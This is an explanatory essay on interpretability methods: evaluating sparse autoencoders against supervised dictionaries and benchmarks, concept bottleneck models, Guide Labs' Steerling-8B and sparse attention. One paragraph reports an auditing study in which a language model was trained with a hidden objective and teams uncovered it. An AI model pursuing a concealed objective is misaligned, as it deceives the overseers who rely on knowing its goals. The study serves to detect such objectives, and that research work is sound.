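When an SAE controls a concept badly, the SAE may be at fault, or the network may have no small set of directions that would do better. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) addressed this ambiguity in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* by building a dictionary from labels and using it as a benchmark.

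They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Three attributes describe each sentence: the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. A supervised dictionary has a direction $u$ for each value of each attribute, so an activation is approximately

$$h \approx \bar h + u_{\text{recipient: Mary}} + u_{\text{repeated: John}} + u_{\text{order: recipient first}},$$

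where $\bar h$ is the average activation. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Anna's.

Makelov and colleagues use three tests that can be applied to any dictionary. The first replaces activations with their reconstructions and checks whether the network can still do the task. It then replaces each activation with the average activation plus whatever the reconstruction missed. If the reconstruction contained everything relevant, this should hurt performance as much as using the average alone. They measure performance by the difference between the log-probabilities of the two names, which reveals smaller effects than accuracy does.

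The test of control uses a second sentence that differs only in the attribute to be changed. An algorithm chooses which active features to remove from the first sentence's activation and which to add from the second's. The choice doesn't depend on how the features are interpreted and can differ for every sentence, so a dictionary isn't penalized just for dividing the information differently than people do. The test accounts for the number of features changed and the size of the edit, because replacing the entire activation would always work.

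For interpretability, they compare the sentences on which a feature is active with those that have a certain property. The $F_1$ score combines precision, the share of active cases with the property, and recall, the share of cases with the property on which the feature is active:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The supervised dictionaries did well on all three tests, so GPT-2 Small has directions that separate and control these attributes. Makelov and colleagues then tested SAEs trained on sentences from the task or on general web text. Both kinds contained interpretable features but gave less control than the supervised dictionaries. SAEs trained on the task needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on web text.

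Two problems recurred in the SAEs trained on the task. In feature occlusion, an SAE learned only one of two relevant attributes, the one with the larger effect on the activation, even when the difference was slight. In over-splitting, an SAE divided an attribute with two values, such as the order of the names, among many features that had no clear meaning. A feature that is active on a quarter of the sentences in which the recipient comes first, and never otherwise, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its $F_1$ is only 0.4. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both problems in toy models, which suggests that they aren't peculiar to this task. Still, the task is narrow and the model is small, and few tasks have attributes that describe the relevant information so completely.

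### RAVEL, AxBench and SAEBench

Larger benchmarks gave similar results. RAVEL (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. For example, copying the right part of the activation for Tokyo into a run about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing one attribute and success at preserving the rest, so a method can't score high by copying the whole activation or by changing nothing. A version of distributed alignment search trained for both goals did best. In 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger ran a similar test on GPT-2 Small, using the countries and continents of cities. Public SAEs struggled to match single neurons, and none came close to distributed alignment search.

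AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests many more concepts on Gemma 2 models. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Mueller and colleagues read these benchmarks, along with MIB, as evidence that SAEs are generally worse than simple supervised methods.

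However, part of the gap in steering comes from how researchers choose SAE features. A feature whose description mentions a concept may detect it in the input without promoting it in the output. After Arad and colleagues removed features with little effect on the output, SAE steering improved two- to threefold and matched supervised methods. The dictionary sometimes did contain the necessary direction, but finding it required testing how features affect the output as well as when they are active.

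SAEBench applies eight tests to more than 200 SAEs. In one test, researchers remove the features that matter most for one class of text and check whether a probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes don't. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure of training, did not reliably lead to better results on such practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, with their coarse and fine groups of atoms, were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts, and their advantage grew with dictionary size.

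### SAE features as inputs to classifiers

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAE features on classification, which should suit SAEs because a few readable features could replace a dense probe. They looked for conditions that might favour SAEs, such as few examples, wrong labels, very unequal classes, or test data unlike the training data. SAE features sometimes performed better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement over the collection alone.

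An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks, and the encoder may lose some. A dense probe can use the whole activation and combine directions freely. SAE features can therefore help only if they make the information easier to learn from, for instance when there are very few labels.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that the failures on shifted data arose because the training examples didn't determine which features would keep working elsewhere. They see this as a reason to constrain SAEs better rather than abandon them. Nanda and colleagues (2025) take a pragmatic position and would judge interpretability methods by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on a substitute task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail on the real one. Both positions imply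 that researchers should test a feature on data unlike those they used to choose it. Supervised probes have moved closer to practical use, and in 2026 Kramár and colleagues described how to build them for production versions of Google's Gemini.

### When nobody has labels

These comparisons all assume that someone already knows the concept and has examples of it. SAEs have a clearer advantage when that isn't true. Marks and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a classifier trained to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the labels didn't determine whether it should use profession or gender. People examined what the classifier's SAE features responded to and removed those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then relied far less on gender, although nobody had supplied examples that separated the two.

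In 2025, another group led by Marks trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using techniques that included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. This mix of methods makes it hard to say how much SAEs contributed, but the teams could not have trained a probe for the objective without already knowing what it was.

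Some useful concepts don't have a name yet. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues used a different extraction method to find concepts in a chess program and taught them to grandmasters, whose play improved. Once researchers have found such a concept, they can collect examples of it, train a probe and test whether steering it changes anything else.

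## What does it cost to build interpretability into training?

Probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) analyze a trained network without changing it. If the network has spread "past tense" over ten features, researchers can use these tools to describe that arrangement but not to improve it. They can instead change the training so that the network has to compute its answers from parts that people can understand.

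*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues for building interpretability into training. Standard training rewards only correct predictions and doesn't push a network to arrange its activations in meaningful units, so there may be no such units for a later method to find. The paper also points out that many networks can reach the same accuracy with different internal workings, so even a perfect explanation of one network may not hold for the next training run. If designers fix in advance a list of concepts that every run has to use, explanations of different runs at least use the same concepts.

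A shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee shared meanings, though. Two runs could use the same list and still store different information under the same name.

The main argument for explaining existing models is that people already use them. Someone who wants to know why a deployed model refused a request learns little from a different model that was built to be readable. A list of concepts fixed in advance also can't include ones that nobody has thought of, such as those that chess grandmasters learned from a program. And if readable models are much weaker, few people will choose them. Madsen and colleagues dispute this last point, which can be tested.

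### Separate, named and used

Separating the factors isn't enough to make a model interpretable, since an opaque network may still compute the answer from them. The factors also come without names. If a β-VAE gives the size of a white shape its own coordinate, someone has to vary that coordinate, look at the resulting images and guess what it represents. For the model to be interpretable, people must be able to name the parts, and the prediction must depend on them.

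Madsen and colleagues turn these requirements into five conditions:

- The named variables take part in computing the output.
- The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a variable.
- The model has met such changes during training, so its response to them is meaningful.
- Each description matches what its variable contains.
- The variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

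The first three concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model can meet the first three even if its descriptions are wrong.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. People first label the training inputs with concepts. One network then learns to predict a score for each concept, and a second function, often just a weighted sum, predicts the answer from the scores alone:

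$$x \;\longrightarrow\; c = \phi(x) \;\longrightarrow\; y = \psi(c).$$

Training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong answers.

For example, a model might call an animal a zebra if $2 \times \text{striped} + 2 \times \text{horse-shaped} - 3$ is positive. A photograph that scores 0.9 for "striped" and 0.95 for "horse-shaped" gives 0.7, so the model answers "zebra". If a person sees that the stripes are only shadows from a fence and sets "striped" to 0, the result falls to −1.1 and the model no longer answers "zebra". An ordinary classifier doesn't allow such a direct correction.

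The correction works as intended only if the "striped" score contains nothing but information about stripes. Leakage, which Mahinpei and colleagues described in 2021, occurs when a score carries information beyond its label. Suppose a bottleneck model has to recognise hearts among the white shapes, but its only concepts are "large" and "small". These say nothing about shape, so an honest model could only guess. But the scores can take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves room for a hidden code:

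| | "Large" | "Small" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heart | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Small heart | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Large square or ellipse | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Small square or ellipse | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model classifies every size correctly. A simple weighted sum is also enough to identify every heart, because the two scores add up to more than 1 only for hearts. Someone reading the explanation would conclude that the model recognises hearts by their size. If they replaced the scores with the true labels, 1 and 0, the sum would always be exactly 1 and the model could no longer recognise hearts.

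Koh and colleagues avoided this by training the second function on the true labels instead of the predicted scores, so it couldn't learn to use the hidden code. But the model still lacks the information that the concept list leaves out, which makes it less accurate. Ismail and colleagues, who extended bottlenecks to generative models in 2024, added a channel of unlabelled concepts for this information. That removes much of the cause of leakage, but the model then has parts that nobody has named.

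### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

At the company Guide Labs, Madsen and colleagues applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within a block in any order. Madsen and colleagues chose this type partly because masks are a familiar input for the model, which lets them measure a word's influence by comparing the word with a mask.

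Just before the output layer, a concept module splits the activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \underbrace{\sum_i k_i K_i}_{\text{known concepts}} + \underbrace{\sum_j u_j U_j}_{\text{unknown concepts}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon}_{\text{residual}}.$$

Each $K_i$ is a learned direction for a concept with a name, and $k_i$, between 0 and 1, is the model's estimate that the concept applies. The $U_j$ and $u_j$ do the same for concepts without names. The output layer is linear, so the score (logit) of every possible token $y$ is also a sum of three parts:

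$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y,$$

where $W_y$ is the output vector for $y$. Anyone can read off how much each concept raised or lowered the score.

The equation holds exactly by definition, because $\varepsilon$ is whatever the other two parts miss, so it would hold even with random directions. The split is informative only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their names suggest, and both depend on training. One loss compares the known concepts with labels, another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones leave out, and a third penalizes overlap between the two groups. Training also switches the residual off at random to limit how much the model relies on it.

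To limit leakage, Madsen and colleagues at first give the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own estimates. They phase out the labels during training because there are none when people use the model. By the end, the output layer receives only the model's estimates, so training again favours hiding extra information in them.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

Nobody had labelled a training corpus of this size with concepts, so Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to do it. A language model first tagged 44 million passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. Madsen and colleagues grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 entries, nearly all of which describe subject matter, though about 80 describe tone.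 A smaller model then labelled roughly 11 billion passages.

The labels apply to whole passages, usually of about 150 tokens, and don't show which words express the concept. The training loss therefore asks only whether the concept appears somewhere among a passage's masked tokens:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t),$$

where $k_t$ is the estimate at token $t$. Three tokens with estimates of 0.5 give 0.875 for the passage, although the model isn't confident about any of them.

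In a small study, nine people saw lists of words typical of passages with a given concept. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. People also rated how well names fitted such lists. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. The names therefore seem sensible, although this second test covered only 34 concepts. Both tests concern the training text, so they don't show what the model's own variables contain. In a test of those variables, a language model rated how well each concept's name fitted the tokens that its direction promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

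The unknown concepts, of which there are about 101,000, or three times as many as the known ones, are harder to assess. To save parameters, Madsen and colleagues build all the unknown concepts' directions from the same 256 basis vectors, so these directions lie in a space of at most 256 dimensions and must overlap heavily. Even the known concepts far outnumber the layer's dimensions, so the module is an overcomplete dictionary with a quarter of its directions labelled, although Madsen and colleagues write that it avoids superposition because each concept has its own direction. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports coherence scores that centre around 0.35 to 0.45 for known concepts and 0.20 to 0.30 for unknown ones, though the two groups' scores overlap substantially.

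### How much passes through known concepts?

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a prediction passes through the concept module as

$$\frac{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}|}{|\text{known}| + |\text{unknown}| + |\text{residual}|},$$

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. The average was 0.876 for the main version of the model and 0.893 after training to follow instructions. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the company's announcement, gives a similar figure of over 84%.

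These figures combine known and unknown concepts, so they don't measure how much passes through named concepts. With a residual of 1, the result is 0.875 whether the known concepts contribute 1 and the unknown ones 6, or the reverse. Using absolute values can also mislead. If the known concepts add 5, the unknown ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the token's whole score equals the residual's contribution, but the measure gives 0.91.

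A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different objection, that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't cause its decisions. The objection fails at the output layer, because removing a concept's term changes the scores by exactly the stated amount if the residual stays fixed. It is stronger for the many layers before the concept module, which could compute an answer in a way that people can't interpret and then activate whichever concepts produce it. Madsen and colleagues don't claim to explain those layers.

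Steering tests show that the design guarantees little by itself. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's direction to the activations from an intermediate layer onwards. They then had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. They combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

| | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
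|---|---|---|---|
| First version, asked for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| First version, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first version, about a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strong the push. Training had not included such pushes, so the model had not learned to respond to them. Madsen and colleagues then added short training phases in which they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating it and using words typical of it. Steering improved, but only to about the level that a simple request in the prompt had already reached.

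### What the concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more with extra mathematics and code. The first stage took 320 graphics processors about 21 days. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. They tested Steerling-8B themselves but took nearly all the other models' scores from their developers' reports.

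| Average benchmark score | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

In the first column, Steerling-8B is about 11% below the average of the others, which supports the claim. But that average includes two older models that score lower than Steerling-8B, and Steerling-8B is 23% below OLMo 2. After instruction training, it is 26% below the average of the others. None of these models was at the frontier in 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance a frontier model would lose if interpretability were built into its training.

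It also doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models differ in data, compute and training method too. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models, both diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute. For each compute budget, they found the best model size, then fitted a curve to the lowest losses.

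The loss fell faster with scale in models that have the module than in models without it, so the increase in loss from adding the concepts did not grow with scale. For next-token models, the fitted curves imply that a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by 34% without the module and 38% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are 31% and 39%. The module takes up about 89% of all parameters in the smallest models but only 4% at 8 billion parameters. The smallest models therefore start at a disadvantage that shrinks as the rest of the network grows, so the faster fall probably doesn't mean that concepts help large models.

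So, as Madsen and colleagues conclude, there is no sign of a penalty that grows with scale. But each curve is based on only four compute budgets, and we can't tell from a faster fall how large the remaining gap is. Measuring it at full size would require training an 8-billion-parameter model in the same way without the module. The module's share of the parameters also stays small only if the concept library stays the same size. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, and with 30 times as many as now, a module of the same design would be about as large as the rest of Steerling-8B.

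In one of their smaller experiments, with models of about a billion parameters, they removed the residual, which forced the whole prediction through the concept module. Capability fell enough that they restored the residual. The final design reduces capability only modestly, partly because the model may still use information that the concepts don't capture.

Madsen and colleagues also report that larger models are easier to interpret. Across the smaller models, all four of their measures of interpretability improved with compute. Two of these are how accurately a model detects known concepts and how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its name. But the trend didn't hold at every stage of training Steerling-8B. The measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts rose sharply late in the first stage. Further training brought it down to 1.5, and instruction training then raised it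 to 2.9.

### Fewer connections

A model can also become easier to understand if its parts interact less, even when they aren't labelled. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attention, which moves information between tokens in a language model. Each layer has several attention heads, and in each head every token normally receives a little information from every earlier token. Tracing an answer back through these links is impractical even in small models.

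Their method adds a gate to every link. The gate for a link from token $j$ to token $i$ is open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the head already computes and $\sigma$ is the same function as in a linear probe. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention weights get small but never reach zero. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the target and eases when the loss rises above it.

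This works on existing models. Draye and colleagues applied it to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion. Only 0.22% of the links in GPT-2 and 0.44% of those in OLMo stayed open. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, compared with 3.48 originally, and 2.29 for OLMo, compared with 2.25. Draye and colleagues describe this as preserving performance, and OLMo largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. But OLMo's increase of 0.04 means that it gives the correct next token about 4% less probability on a typical prediction. The sequences were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

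Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of parts that accounts for at least 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to a hundred times fewer links between parts. In a task of copying a sequence of letters, the remaining heads in GPT-2 showed a well-known pattern in which each token attends to the token a fixed distance before it.

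A short list of links shows where information travels but doesn't identify the information, because each link carries a whole vector that can mix many concepts. The feedforward blocks between the attention layers also stay as dense as before. Draye and colleagues therefore combined sparse attention with transcoders, which describe those blocks in terms of features. With fewer heads involved, it became easier to tell which heads connected one feature to another.

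Weight-sparse transformers apply the idea to the whole network by fixing most weights at zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. These connections are the same for every input, whereas attention gates can open for one sentence and close for the next. Fixed connections are easier to study, but they restrict the network more. A sparse network must be much wider than a dense one to have as many nonzero weights, and standard hardware gains little from scattered zeros because it is built for dense matrices.

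### Adding named concepts to an SAE

A less demanding option is to leave the network alone and build the names into the SAE. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) did this for models that process images in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with an ordinary SAE with 65,536 atoms, trained on the image model CLIP, and scored every atom for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, they measured how closely an atom's activity across many images matched CLIP's scores for how well those images fit a concept name. For steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a language model that gets its visual input from CLIP, increased the atom's activation and asked for one word describing the picture. An atom scored well if the answer was close in meaning to its name.

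Only 19% of atoms were above average on both interpretability and steerability. The other 81% aren't necessarily useless, since "above average" is relative. Separately, 39% of atoms were above average on interpretability and 44% on steerability, so we would expect 17% to be above average on both if the two scores were unrelated. An atom that is easy to interpret is therefore hardly more likely than any other to be good for steering.

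Many concepts that a user might want were also missing. In one list of 4,729 concepts related to the SAE's training images, 27% were not the best name for any atom. In another list of 7,827 concepts, 45% were not.

Kulkarni and colleagues removed the weakest atoms, froze the remaining 30,000, and added new atoms for the missing names. CLIP again supplied the labels, by scoring how well each name fits each image, so nobody had to label anything by hand. The encoder for the new atoms learns to match these labels, and the decoder learns directions that the encoder detects as the same concept when given the reconstruction. Both also learn to restore what the removed atoms had contributed. The training runs on a single GPU.

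Across three systems, the average scores rose by 32% for interpretability and 14.5% for steerability. The breakdown for LLaVA shows where the improvement came from:

| | Interpretability | Steerability (all other atoms off) |
|---|---|---|
| All original atoms | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Removed atoms | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept atoms | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New named atoms | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new atoms together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

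Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving the weak atoms out of the average. The kept atoms alone would have scored 0.238 for interpretability and 0.263 for steerability, so adding the new atoms raised interpretability slightly and lowered steerability slightly. The new atoms are still useful to someone who needs one of the missing concepts, since they are easier to interpret than the kept atoms and steer better than the average original atom. But CLIP models supplied both the training labels and the interpretability scores, so any mistakes those models share would go unnoticed.

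Kulkarni and colleagues mention a similar method for language models, AlignSAE, which keeps all the original atoms and uses a penalty to separate the named ones from the rest. In both methods, the named atoms belong to the SAE, and the network never learned to compute with them. This approach therefore doesn't reduce the network's capability, but it also doesn't make the network's predictions depend on the names.

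### One geometry for both

Steerling's concept module and an SAE use almost the same formula. Both describe an activation as a sum of directions with non-negative weights, plus an error. The possible sums form a cone with its tip at the origin, and the directions determine its shape. In a bottleneck model, people set the directions through their labels, while an SAE learns them from the activations. A hybrid fixes the directions for some named concepts and learns the rest.

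This suggests that we can check whether an SAE has captured a named concept by testing whether the concept's direction lies inside the SAE's cone. Suppose an SAE has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A concept in the direction (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone, because it equals 0.35 times the first atom plus 0.75 times the second. A concept in the direction (0, 1) lies outside, because it would need −0.75 times the first atom, and the weights can't be negative. The closest point in the cone is (0.48, 0.64), which is 0.6 away. A concept may lie inside the cone as a combination of atoms even if it isn't the best name for any single atom, and so counts as missing in Kulkarni and colleagues' test.

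Being inside the cone means little if the cone is very wide. The cone of the three atoms at 120 degrees, for example, is the whole plane, so it contains every concept, including meaningless ones. With tens of thousands of atoms in a few thousand dimensions, an SAE's cone may easily cover the whole space. A more informative test would count how many atoms the concept needs. If one or two are enough, a person could find and use them, but if it takes 50, the SAE contains only the parts needed to build the concept, as it does for every other concept in the cone.
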